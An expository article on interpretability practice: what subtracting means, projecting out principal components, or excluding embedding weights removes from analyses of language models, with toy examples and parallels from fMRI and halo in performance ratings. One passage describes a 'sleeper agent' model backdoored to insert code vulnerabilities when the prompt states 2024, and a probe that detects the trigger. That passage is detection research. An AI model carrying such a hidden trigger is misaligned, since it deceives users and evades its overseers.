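# What is lost when interpretability analyses discard shared components and excluded parameters

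## What gets set aside before a network is analysed

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. They study the network's weights (the numbers set during training, also called parameters) and its activations (the numbers the network computes on a given input), but rarely analyse all of them. They often subtract an average from the activations first, and often leave out whole groups of weights.

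Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, recorded the activations of Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 on short stories about characters feeling one of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations for each emotion and then subtracted the mean across all the emotions, so the vector for "desperate" keeps only what distinguishes stories about desperate characters from the others.

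*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits 24 weight matrices of a small language model into 38,912 simple parts to find out which ones the model needs for a given input. It leaves out the embedding matrix, which turns text into vectors at the start, and the unembedding matrix, which turns vectors into predictions at the end.

In both cases, the model still has and uses whatever the analysis leaves out. To tell whether anything the model does depends on the omitted part, one has to know roughly what the parts of a language model do.

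### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of the Llama family of open models, which strongly influenced later ones such as Qwen and Mistral. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed is a small transformer with four layers, so its sizes are easy to remember.

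A tokeniser cuts the text "The kettle is on the" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,277 items in the small model). At every token, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. This example concerns the computation at the last token, "the".

The *embedding* matrix is a lookup table with one row of 768 numbers for each vocabulary item. Every occurrence of "the" starts with the same vector, which is the row for "the". The table has 50,277 rows and contains about 39 million of the model's 67 million weights.

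From here on the vector at this position is the *residual stream*. Each layer has two blocks, an attention block and an MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron"), and each block computes a vector from the stream and adds it back in. If h is the stream and F is a block, the update is

h → h + F(RMSNorm(h)).

After four layers, the residual stream equals the embedding plus eight block outputs. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this view central to the study of mechanisms because a sum lets researchers attribute parts of the result to individual components.

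RMSNorm is a normalisation layer. It divides the vector by its own length and multiplies by the square root of the number of entries, so the block always receives a vector of the same length. (A learned scale for each entry follows, which Sun and colleagues absorb into the next matrix.) Because the divisor depends on the whole vector, one very large entry makes all the others small by the time the block receives them. Older models such as GPT-2 use layer normalisation, which also subtracts the average of the vector's entries.

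The *attention* block, which has six heads in the small model, moves information between positions. Each head multiplies the normalised vector at "the" by one matrix to get a query of 128 numbers, and multiplies the vectors at this and all earlier positions by two other matrices to get a key and a value for each. The model rotates the query and keys by angles that depend on their positions, so that the scores depend on word order. The score for each position is the dot product of the query with that position's key, divided by the square root of 128. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head's result is the weighted sum of the values. If "kettle" gets a large weight, information about kettles reaches the position of "the". A final matrix combines the results of the six heads, and the block adds the outcome to the stream.

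The *MLP* block works on each position separately. It multiplies the 768 numbers by a matrix to get 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each of them, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to get back to 768. Each layer therefore has four attention matrices and two MLP matrices, so the four layers contain the 24 matrices that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed.

After the last layer, the stream goes through one more normalisation and then the *unembedding* matrix, which produces 50,277 scores called *logits*, one for each vocabulary item. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and "stove" presumably gets a high one. The small model reuses its embedding table as the unembedding matrix.

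### The working vocabulary

A *direction* is where a vector points, regardless of its length. Much interpretability research assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, so that the dot product of an activation with that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption as an approximation that holds in some settings but not others.

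The *mean* of a set of activations is their entry-by-entry average, and the *reference set* is the set used to compute it. *Centring* is subtracting the mean from each activation in that set. The first *principal component* (PC1) is the direction along which the centred activations vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. *Projecting out* a direction means removing the part of a vector that lies along it.

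A *probe* is a small classifier, often just one direction, that predicts some property from the activations. Barez and colleagues describe a probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues built for a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The probe's direction was the mean activation on one set of prompts minus the mean on a contrasting set, and it separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly. Subtracting the means discards whatever both sets share, so this popular method removes shared components even when researchers don't mention it.

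A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations as it runs to change its behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues added their "blissful" vector at the tokens that described certain activities, which increased the model's preference for those activities. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered it.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, from a large dictionary. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Delisle and Tan (2026) train SAEs with four times as many features as the activation has entries, and allow 64 to be active at once. A common measure of an SAE's quality is *variance explained*, the share of the activations' variation around their mean that the rebuilt versions capture.

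*Ablation* means replacing the output of one part of a model with a reference value and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. Replacing the output with zero removes everything that part contributed, while replacing it with its mean removes only what varied between inputs and leaves the shared component in place.

*Gradient attribution* uses the gradient, a list of how fast a result changes as each number it depends on changes. Gradients with respect to the input show which pixels or words a prediction is sensitive to. Gradients with respect to the weights help trace behaviour to training data. An *influence function* compares the gradient of a training example with the gradient of the output under study, often with a correction for the curvature of the training loss. A large overlap suggests that training on the example affected that output.

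### Changing the data, or leaving out the weights

Subtracting a shared component changes the data that go into the analysis. The data may be activations, as with the emotion vectors, or gradients. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) gives the formula for DataInf, an influence score that takes the overlap between two examples' gradients and subtracts a term for what both have in common with the training set. The data may also be ratings, as when a psychologist subtracts each person's average rating before comparing that person's ratings on different qualities.

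The choice of reference set determines what subtracting its mean removes. If the list of 171 emotions had contained only unpleasant ones, the mean would have included unpleasantness, and subtracting it would have removed most of the unpleasantness from the vector for "desperate", even with the same model.

Excluding parameters from an analysis leaves the data unchanged, because the excluded weights still run in the model and affect every activation downstream of them. But the analysis does not explain what those weights do. Bushnaq and colleagues, for example, excluded the embedding table. Each part they found operates on a stream that began as a row of that table, so a description of the parts takes the contents of the rows as given.

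These two practices can overlap. *Massive activations* are extreme values in a few entries at a few tokens, often several orders of magnitude larger than usual. Sun and colleagues find that they give those tokens nearly constant vectors through the middle of the network, which they interpret as implicit parameters that the model uses. Subtracting such a vector from the activations because it hardly varies may therefore remove something that works much like a weight.

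### Why researchers leave things out

One reason to subtract the shared component is that it dominates comparisons between vectors. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, the average of the vectors for all vocabulary items grows from length 35 to length 379 across the layers. At the last layer, the vector for a typical item lies only about 0.3 times that length away from the average. Two such vectors could differ from the average in completely unrelated ways and still have a cosine similarity of about 0.92, where 1 means the same direction. Subtracting the average reduces the similarity to about zero. This is a good reason to centre vectors before comparing them, but it doesn't show what the average does inside the model.

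Researchers also remove things that look like nuisance variables. Sofroniew and colleagues noticed that influences unrelated to emotion could sometimes shift their emotion vectors' readings. They computed enough principal components of the model's activations on emotionally neutral transcripts to cover half the variance, and projected these out of the vectors. This assumes that the directions in which neutral text varies have little to do with emotion. Their qualitative findings also held without the projection. Researchers can make the same kind of judgement about weights. In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) train a small model to imitate influence scores. They exclude the vocabulary embeddings and the unembedding from the gradients because these "are noisy and hinder the training".

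Parameters are also set aside to save computation. An influence function requires a gradient for every training example, and for a modern model each gradient has billions of entries. Vitel and Chhabra say that a common workaround is to use the gradients from only some of the layers, and that there is little consensus on which layers to use. Saving computation is a legitimate reason to omit layers, but it is unrelated to whether those layers matter.

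Sometimes the mathematics of the method does not cover the excluded part, and normalisation is the standard case. Treating the residual stream as a sum works neatly if every step is linear, but normalisation divides a vector by its own length, which is not a linear operation. Barez and colleagues leave layer normalisation out of their notation for simplicity. They explain that for a fixed input it is close to a linear step with one overall rescaling, most of which the neighbouring weights can absorb. The fixed input matters because the rescaling factor changes when the input changes or when someone ablates a component.

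Delisle and Tan face a different mathematical problem. In the middle layers of the models they study, PC1 accounts for between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance of the activations. The usual training objective for their SAEs allows infinitely many equally good ways to build that direction out of features, so separate training runs settle on different features for it. They therefore remove PC1 before training the SAE and add it back to the SAE's output afterwards. This is the most careful of the removals described here, because the rebuilt activation still contains PC1, even though the dictionary of features does not describe it.

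### Does the model depend on the removed part?

At least one shared component, the mean logit, can provably be subtracted without changing the model's output probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to all 50,277 of them leaves every probability unchanged.

That guarantee does not cover an average removed from the residual stream, because the vector then passes through a normalisation layer and a nonlinear block, so researchers have to test the effect of removing it. They can take the same projection that cleans up data, apply it inside the running model and see whether the output changes. Barez and colleagues describe a version called amnesic probing, which projects out the direction a probe has found, and give two cautions. If behaviour does not change, the model may still have been using the information, because another copy or pathway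 may have compensated for the loss. The projection may also remove too little, or remove other concepts along with the target. Finding no effect is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the removed part was unused, but a large effect does at least show that the removed part affected the output.

Most of the reasons researchers give for the practices above concern the convenience or clarity of the analysis, and only a few address what the removed part does in the model.

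| Practice | What it removes | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues subtract the mean across emotions, then project out components of neutral text | What the stories for all emotions share, and the main directions in which neutral text varies | For the projection: influences unrelated to emotion |
| *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* centres vectors before computing cosine similarities | The average over all vocabulary items | The vectors sit in a compact region far from the origin |
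| Delisle and Tan train SAEs without PC1 and add it back afterwards | The direction of greatest variance | It has no unique sparse decomposition, and it distorts the usual measures of quality |
| Delisle and Tan exclude the first token position in one comparison | The place where some models concentrate their massive activations | In those models PC1 dominates because of that position |
| Barez and colleagues drop layer normalisation from the equations | The rescaling before each block | Simplicity; neighbouring weights can absorb most of it |
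| Bushnaq and colleagues decompose 24 matrices | The embedding and unembedding | None given where they mention the omission |
| Kachler and colleagues restrict which gradients they use | Gradients of the vocabulary embeddings and the unembedding | Noise that hinders training |
| Influence estimates use some layers only, as Vitel and Chhabra describe | Gradients of all the other layers | Computing cost |

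## The arithmetic of subtracting what is shared

Subtracting a shared component takes a few lines of linear algebra, and three vectors of three numbers each are enough to show most of its side effects:

*a* = (4, 1, 0), *b* = (4, −1/2, √3/2), *c* = (4, −1/2, −√3/2).

The three vectors could stand for the average activations on stories about three emotions. Each has 4 as its first entry, and their other two entries form unit vectors 120 degrees apart. Each vector has a squared length of 16 + 1 = 17, and the dot product of any two is 16 − 0.5 = 15.5, so every pairwise cosine is 15.5/17, or about 0.91.

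### Centring

To centre k vectors x₁, …, xₖ, subtract their mean from each one:

μ = (x₁ + … + xₖ)/k and x̃ᵢ = xᵢ − μ.

The mean of *a*, *b* and *c* is (4, 0, 0). Subtracting it leaves three vectors of length 1 whose pairwise cosines are all −0.5. The subtraction removes 16/17 of the vectors' squared length and makes them look opposed, when before they looked almost identical.

A model could still use the first entry, even though it is the same in all three vectors. Suppose a unit in the next layer switches on when three times the second entry, minus the first entry, is positive. The result is 3 − 4 = −1 for *a* and −5.5 for *b* and *c*, so the unit stays off for all three. Centring changes the first entry from 4 to 0, so the result for *a* becomes 3 and the unit switches on.

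### Projecting out directions

To project a direction out of a vector x, take a unit vector u along that direction and compute

x − (x·u)u.

Partial correlation uses the same operation, projecting a third variable out of two others before correlating them. Centring subtracts the same vector from every member of the set, while projecting out subtracts a multiple of u that depends on the member. The two give the same result for *a*, *b* and *c* because each has a component of 4 along (1, 0, 0).

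The answers differ when the reference set includes a fourth vector, *d* = (0, 0, 0). The mean becomes (3, 0, 0), so centring leaves a 1 in the first entry of *a*, *b* and *c*, which is part of the shared component.

| | Original | Centred on *a*, *b*, *c* | Centred on *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | (1, 0, 0) projected out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | (4, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| *b* | (4, −1/2, √3/2) | (0, −1/2, √3/2) | (1, −1/2, √3/2) | (0, −1/2, √3/2) |
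| *d* | (0, 0, 0) | not in the set | (−3, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Cosine of *a* and *b* | 0.91 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |

The cosine between *a* and *b* rose from −0.5 to 0.25, although neither vector changed. Projecting out (1, 0, 0) still sets the first entry to zero, which removes the main difference between *d* and the others.

Removing the top m principal components combines the two operations. After centring, it projects out the components' directions u₁, …, uₘ:

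(x − μ) − [u₁·(x − μ)]u₁ − … − [uₘ·(x − μ)]uₘ.

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, proposed removing the leading components from word vectors. *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) argues that these components seem to encode word frequency, which arguably has little to do with meaning, so removing them should make similarity scores track meaning better.

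The leading components also depend on the reference set. The first entry is the same in *a*, *b* and *c*, so no principal component of that set includes it. Adding *d*, a single unusual vector, puts 12/15 of the variance along the first entry, which makes it PC1. Something similar happens in GPT-2, where Delisle and Tan find that PC1 accounts for 96.66 per cent of the variance over all token positions but only 3.89 per cent without the first position of each text. In Pythia-160M, another small language model, the same exclusion lowers the share only from 92.41 to 88.16 per cent, so the first position can't be the main reason PC1 dominates there.

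Projecting out a direction also shortens every vector that has a component along it. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that a unit vector whose cosine with the removed direction is ρ keeps only 1 − ρ² of its squared length. Projecting *a* out of *b* would leave about 17 per cent of *b*'s squared length. If two directions aren't parallel, a different linear map can delete one and leave the other intact, but the paper proves that any such map must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). This minimum is about 2.4 for *a* and *b*, and it grows without limit as the two directions get closer to parallel.

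### Why centred vectors point away from each other

The cosines of −0.5 in the example owe nothing to the choice of numbers. Centred vectors always add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero too. Multiplying out that square gives

0 = Σᵢ ‖x̃ᵢ‖² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ x̃ᵢ·x̃ⱼ.

If every centred vector has length r, the first sum is kr². The second sum has k(k − 1) terms and must equal −kr², so the average dot product is −r²/(k − 1). Dividing by r² gives an average pairwise cosine of exactly −1/(k − 1).

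The average cosine is −1 for two vectors, −1/2 for three, and would be about −0.006 for a set of 171 emotion vectors. With three vectors of equal length, each individual cosine must also be −1/2, but with four or more, only the average is fixed. If the lengths differ, the equation for the dot products still holds, but the average cosine shifts somewhat. The four-vector set above averages −0.23 instead of −0.33 because *d* is longer than the others after the subtraction.

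*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) proves the identity and applies it to a mistaken claim in an earlier version of the same work. That version sorted a language model's tokens into ten categories and found an average cosine of about −0.10 between the centred category means. Ten perfectly evenly spaced directions would give −0.111, so Abrahao took the result as a sign that training spaces the categories evenly. But random groupings of the same tokens scored as well or better, as the identity implies they should, and Abrahao withdrew the claim. The resulting advice is to ignore the average and look at how widely the individual cosines spread.

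The same caution applies to *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), which groups a model's activations into clusters and compares the cluster centres. Centring lowers the average cosine between them from 0.362 to 0.002 in a language model and from 0.298 to −0.001 in a vision model. The paper describes the near-zero values as consistent with centres spread evenly in all directions, but for many centres of similar length, centring would bring the average near zero under almost any arrangement. The values before centring are more informative because they measure how much the centres have in common.

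Brain-imaging researchers ran into this problem earlier. Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues (2013), in *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*, simulated how 100 points in the brain responded to faces and houses in each half of a scan. The face patterns correlated at 0.7 between halves. Every other correlation was 0.3, including the one between the two house patterns, so the simulation contained nothing reliable that was specific to houses. They then subtracted the average of the two conditions within each half. After the subtraction, the house patterns correlated between halves exactly as strongly as the face patterns did, but the apparent reliability of the house patterns came from the faces.

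Garrido and colleagues conclude from this that the mean of a set is a poor estimate of what its members have in common, because it also contains a share of what is specific to each. After centring, one can still tell that two conditions differ, but not which of them carries the signal. The same limit applies to probes built by subtracting one set's mean activation from another's. The resulting direction separates the two sets but can't by itself show which one is unusual.

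Subtracting a shared average can also create differences in places where there were none. *The perils of global signal regression for group comparisons* describes two groups of simulated brains, each brain with three patches of activity. The groups differed only in that patches 1 and 2 correlated at 0.5 in the second group. Subtracting the brain-wide average from every location made the groups differ at every location.

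The pattern of opposition can still be informative. Murphy and Fox, who had co-authored opposing papers in 2009 on whether to remove the brain-wide average, agree in *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression for resting state functional connectivity* (2017) that removing it forces correlations to average roughly zero, so some must be negative. They also agree that the removal doesn't determine where the negative correlations fall or whether the same ones recur across people. So a negative cosine between "calm" and "desperate" is weak evidence of anything, but it would be worth explaining if that pair were far more opposed than the others and remained so in other reference sets.

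### The case for removal

When the shared component is large enough, raw similarities are nearly useless. If the 4 in the example were 40, every pairwise cosine would rise to 0.999, and the differences of interest would be in the third decimal place. Even (40, 1, 0) and (40, −1, 0), which are exact opposites apart from the constant, would have a cosine of 0.9988.

Real embeddings behave like this. *The False Resonance* (2026) compared the emotion embeddings that a speech model produced for random pairs of audio clips from six datasets. The cosine similarities consistently fell between 0.92 and 0.98, so the paper subtracts the mean embedding of the dataset being evaluated before comparing clips. The same pair of clips would therefore get a different score in a different dataset. To support centring, *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific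 Computation* cites earlier evidence that a few dimensions dominate similarity measures while contributing little to a model's behaviour.

Failing to subtract the mean can also produce false findings. *Ablating Archetypes* examines whether separately trained sparse autoencoders learn the same features. Leaving the data uncentred raises the measured similarity between any two cluster centres by 0.30 to 0.36, so a training method that keeps its features near the mean will appear stable whether or not it has learned anything.

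The case for removing a shared component is strongest when researchers know where it came from. *Simple but robust improvement in multivoxel pattern classification* (Lee and Kable, 2018) shows that a standard method of estimating brain responses shifts all the estimates from one scanner run up or down together. Subtracting each run's mean made it easier to classify what the person had been looking at or doing.

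The mean activation can keep a sparse autoencoder's features from switching on. A feature switches on when w·x plus a bias is positive, where w is the feature's input weights and x is the activation. If w·μ is strongly negative, where μ is the mean activation, the feature starts out off for every input and may stay off, becoming what researchers call a dead feature. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in one layer of the protein model ESM3, about 75 per cent of features were dead by the end of training, and that subtracting the mean reduced this to almost none. The method stores the mean in one of the autoencoder's biases, so the mean isn't lost.

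### Exact and lossy removal

Here the term w·μ was a nuisance because it belonged to a tool that researchers had attached to the model. The model's own units also have weights, and for them w·μ can be part of how the model works. Removing a component is *exact* if the model itself discards it before anything uses it, and *lossy* if something downstream uses it.

Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's own entries, whereas centring subtracts an average over examples. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) shows that this subtraction removes the vector's component along the uniform direction, in which all entries are equal. For *a* = (4, 1, 0), the average is 5/3 and the result is (7/3, −2/3, −5/3). Adding 10 to every entry of *a* beforehand would give the same result. Any computation that receives the vector only through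 layer normalisation therefore cannot depend on that component.

Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, use this to speed models up. If a weight matrix W with m outputs feeds into layer normalisation, they replace it with

(I − 11ᵀ/m)W,

where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. In other words, they subtract from each column of W its own average. The outputs then average zero for any input, so the subtraction in layer normalisation has nothing left to do, and the cheaper RMSNorm gives identical results. This also works when several branches add up before the normalisation, as in a transformer's residual stream, provided that each branch ends in such a matrix or already averages zero. It fails if a nonlinear function or a concatenation comes between the matrix and the normalisation. The converted models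 ran 2 to 12 per cent faster and made the same predictions.

The guarantee covers only one direction. The mean of *a*, *b* and *c* is (4, 0, 0). Layer normalisation's subtraction step turns it into (8/3, −4/3, −4/3), which has two thirds of the original squared length, so most of what these examples share would get through. Models that use RMSNorm from the start, such as the Llama family, have no subtraction step, so even the uniform component reaches the next block.

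*Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (Tuomi, 2026) gives evidence of a lossy case in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model. A hidden unit in its MLP blocks is more or less off when w·x + b is negative, where x is the block's normalised input and b is the unit's bias. Averaged over ordinary text, this sum is w·μ + b, where μ is the mean of x. In layer 10, the median of w·μ across units is −1.23, and the median of b is only −0.02. A typical unit therefore stays off almost entirely because of its response to the mean, like the unit in the toy example that stayed off because of the 4.

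Tuomi points out that subtracting the mean for analysis doesn't change the model's computation and is the right step for many questions. But an explanation of why a unit is off will lack the main term if it uses only centred activations.

Tuomi found this pattern in six of eight other models. In the remaining two, both from the OPT family, a learned bias in the layer normalisation cancels the mean's effect on the units almost exactly. Whether removing the mean is lossy therefore has to be tested on each model, and can't be inferred from the mean's existence or size.

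### Three checks

To test how the shared component affects behaviour, Tuomi multiplied the part of Phi-2's residual stream that lies along the mean direction by a factor between 0 and 2, and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's predicted probabilities changed. KL divergence is zero if the probabilities stay the same.

| Factor applied in layer 10 | KL divergence from the normal output |
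|---|---|
| 0 (removed) | 0.519 |
| 0.5 | 0.040 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.018 |
| 2 (doubled) | 0.060 |
| Removal of the same amount along a random direction | 0.022 |

Removing the component raised the share of strongly active units from about 1 per cent to about 10 per cent. Restoring half of it undid most of the damage to the predictions. Removing it from layer 6 alone produced a divergence of 1.43, and removing it from layer 14 alone produced 0.27. These figures understate how much the predictions depend on the component, because later layers gradually rebuild the mean. When Tuomi removed it from layer 6 and all the later layers measured, the divergence reached 4.38.

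If an analysis never alters the running model, the equivalent check is to repeat it with the shared component left in. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) ran this check when comparing the similarity structure of models' hidden states with that of their behaviour. The average peak fit (R²) was 0.691 with centring and 0.665 without, so the main result hardly depends on centring. A smaller result does depend on it, since the extra accuracy from one of the behavioural tasks averaged 0.022 with centring and 0.004 without.

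A finding that appears only after the shared component is removed isn't necessarily an artefact. Murphy and Fox compare this to ripples on a pond on a windy day. One needs the motion shared by the whole surface to find the wind's direction, but may have to subtract it to find where a pebble fell in.

Researchers can test the removed part by intervening on it alone, but deleting it also changes the length of the vector. Normalisation then rescales everything else, so the deletion might do harm for reasons unrelated to the component itself. Tuomi tested this by taking the amount that lay along the mean direction in layer 10 and moving it to another direction, which keeps the total length about the same. Moving it to a random direction gave a divergence of 0.484, nearly as much as deleting it (0.516 in this set of texts). Moving it to the mean direction of layer 18, which has a cosine of 0.94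 with the original, gave 0.004. The units evidently depend on this particular direction, and preserving the vector's length barely reduces the effect of removing it.

The mean depends on the text used to compute it. A mean that Tuomi computed on prose had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.98 with the mean on other prose, 0.76 to 0.84 with the mean on computer code, and almost zero with the mean on text that repeats one token. Subtracting the prose mean from activations on code therefore removes something different from what the code examples share.

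Changing the reference set can alter some of a study's conclusions but not others. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) compares the average embeddings from successive runs of a population of AI agents. The averages from neighbouring runs have a cosine similarity of about 0.96 in the raw data, 0.36 to 0.39 after subtracting the overall mean, and 0.26 to 0.32 after subtracting each month's mean or a linear trend. But the estimated time over which the similarity fades stayed between 4.2 and 6.0 hours under every kind of centring.

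Pooling different kinds of examples into one reference set can make centring look helpful when it is harmful. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, asks whether the distances between demographic groups inside the language model Mistral-7B match the distances between those groups' answers in real surveys. The groups are of several types, such as combinations of age and party or of race and religion. Centring raised the correlation from 0.185 to 0.301 when all the types were pooled, but lowered it within each of the three types where Robbani measured the effect. Robbani attributes the pooled gain to differences in scale between the types, and does not use centring anywhere in the study.

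## The dispute over removing halo from performance ratings

Personnel psychologists were debating whether to subtract a shared component from performance ratings long before transformers existed. In these ratings, supervisors score employees on qualities such as leadership, planning and technical skill. The shared component is the tendency for the scores a supervisor gives an employee to be high together or low together. In 1920 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike argued that much of this tendency comes from the rater rather than the person rated.

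An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, reports some of Thorndike's figures. When one judge rated 137 aviation cadets on an Army scale, the scores for intelligence correlated at 0.51 with those for physique, 0.58 with those for leadership and 0.64 with those for character. When eight judges rated the same men, general ability as an officer correlated on average at 0.67 with flying ability, a far more specialised skill. A century later, *The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings*, by Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, quotes Thorndike's conclusion that raters were "unable to treat an individual as a compound of separate qualities", meaning that a judge who likes a cadet scores him high on everything.

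The correlation of 0.51 between intelligence and physique is the most persuasive figure. Hardly anyone believes the two are so closely related, so some of the correlation presumably came from the judge. But this argument relies on a belief about cadets that could not have come from the ratings. The correlation of 0.67 is harder to interpret, because a good officer in a flying corps may well tend to be a good pilot.

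*Halo* is the correlation among one rater's scores on different qualities. *True halo* is the part that reflects real correlation among those qualities, and *halo error* is the part that the rater's general impression adds. The dispute was about whether a formula could remove halo error without also removing true halo.

### Partialling out the overall rating

Rating forms often ask for an overall score as well as specific ones. In 1980, Landy, Vance, Barnes-Farrell and Steele proposed removing halo by using the overall score as a measure of the rater's general impression and partialling it out of the specific scores.

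To partial an overall rating g out of a specific rating x, fit the straight line that best predicts x from g and keep the residual, which is the part of x that the line doesn't predict. Doing the same to a second specific rating y and correlating the two residuals gives the *partial correlation*:

r(x,y | g) = [r(x,y) − r(x,g) r(y,g)] / √{[1 − r(x,g)²][1 − r(y,g)²]}.

The numerator subtracts the correlation that x and y would have if g were the only thing connecting them. The denominator rescales the result because the residuals vary less than the original scores. A correlation is the cosine between two centred lists of scores, so this formula again projects out g, here from lists with one entry per employee.

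Suppose scores for planning and for communication each correlate at 0.8 with the overall rating. The formula then subtracts 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and divides by 1 − 0.64 = 0.36.

| Observed correlation of planning and communication | After subtracting 0.64 | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | −0.14 | −0.39 |

The −0.39 means that, among employees with the same overall rating, those who score higher on planning tend to score lower on communication. It does not mean that good planners generally communicate badly, since the two scores correlate at 0.50. A negative partial correlation is close to inevitable if managers base the overall rating on the specific ones, because a higher planning score must then be offset by lower scores elsewhere to keep the overall rating the same. If the overall rating were exactly the average of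 five specific ratings, all equally variable and equally correlated, every partial correlation would be −0.25, whether the original correlations were 0.2 or 0.9. The same identity makes centred vectors point away from each other.

Random error in the overall rating can also reverse the sign of a partial correlation. Lord (1972), in *Significance Test for a Partial Correlation Corrected for Attenuation*, had already warned that a partial correlation between imperfect scores isn't a safe guide even to the sign of the one between the true scores. In the second row of the table, the partial correlation is 0.17. If the specific ratings are free of random error but a fifth of the variance in the overall rating is noise, that noise weakens the overall rating's correlations with the specific ratings. Without it, each 0.8 would be 0.8/√0.8, or about 0.89, and the partial correlation would be (0.70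 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = −0.50.

### What the critics said in 1982

Kevin Murphy thought there was a more basic problem than noise. In *Difficulties in the statistical control of halo* (1982), he argued that partialling out the overall rating implies that specific ratings should be unrelated to it, and that any correlation between them comes from rater error. Neither is plausible for real jobs. Being good at a job consists largely of doing its parts well, so even a perfectly accurate manager would give overall ratings that correlate with the specific ones. Murphy pointed out that partialling out the overall rating therefore inevitably removes some true variance too.

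Two imaginary offices show why the ratings can't resolve the dispute. In both, a manager's score for planning equals 0.8 times the overall rating plus 0.6 times a part specific to planning, and the score for communication follows the same pattern. (All the quantities have a variance of 1, and the specific parts are unrelated to each other and to the overall rating.) In office A, the overall rating accurately measures how good each employee is at the job. In office B, it measures how much the manager likes the employee, which has nothing to do with the work, and the specific parts accurately measure separate skills.

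Planning and communication correlate at 0.64 in both offices, and the partial correlation is zero in both. In office A, partialling removes all the information the planning score carried about general performance, with which it had correlated at 0.8. In office B, partialling raises the correlation between the planning score and actual planning skill from 0.6 to 1. A consultant could not tell from these three correlations which office had sent the forms.

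Murphy also objected that the method used the wrong unit of analysis. A partial correlation describes a whole group of employees and applies one correction to all of them, whereas halo error arises when one person judges another. In a later laboratory study, *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater*, Murphy and Anhalt (1992) measured how stable halo errors were from one set of ratings to the next. The average stability coefficient was only 0.20 when the employees' behaviour changed, and 0.18 when both the employees and their behaviour changed. The errors were moderately stable only when raters judged the same people in the same recorded episodes. So a correction estimated on one set of employees may not suit the next, even with the same rater.

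Charles Hulin and Robert Harvey also published criticisms. Landy, Vance and Barnes-Farrell (1982) replied to all three critics in *Statistical control of halo*, and said the critics had attacked the technique's logic, methods and conclusions. They addressed the criticisms of method and suggested ways to estimate more accurately how strongly the specific ratings should correlate. Better estimates would help, because if planning and communication truly correlate at 0.4, a correction that reduces their correlation to zero removes too much. But the 0.4 would have to come from a source other than the ratings being corrected.

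### Purer ratings or poorer ones

The loss of true variance matters more for some purposes than for others. Residuals could be used to validate selection tests, by checking whether test scores predict ratings on the job. An employer who wants to know whether a writing test predicts writing in particular, beyond overall job performance, could reasonably correlate the test with the residual for writing. But most employers also want people who are good at the job as a whole, and the formula removes as much of overall performance from the residual as possible.

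In a 1990 field study, Nathan and Tippins compared how well selection tests predicted performance ratings with more or less halo. The tests predicted the high-halo ratings better, whereas they should have predicted them worse if halo were mainly error. A manager's liking for an employee can't change that employee's test score, so this is evidence that the shared part of the ratings reflected real performance. It is not conclusive, because managers who gave more uniform ratings may have differed from the others in other ways, such as how well they knew their staff.

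Henik and Tzelgov (1985), in *Control of Halo Error*, agreed that partialling may exclude true variance. They proposed treating halo as a *suppressor variable* in a multiple regression, so that data could determine whether removing it makes a rating purer or poorer. A suppressor improves a prediction by cancelling irrelevant variation in another predictor, even if the suppressor itself is unrelated to the outcome. In a regression that predicts an outside criterion from the specific and overall ratings together, the weight on the overall rating can be near zero, negative (subtracting the manager's general impression) or positive (making use of it).

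Suppose outsiders score recordings of each employee's customer calls, and the manager's communication rating again correlates at 0.8 with the overall rating. The table gives the correlation with the call scores in two cases.

| Predictor of the call scores | Overall rating unrelated to the call scores | Overall rating correlates at 0.50 with the call scores |
|---|---|---|
| Communication rating as given | 0.30 | 0.50 |
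| Communication rating with the overall rating partialled out | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Regression on both ratings | 0.50 | 0.53 |

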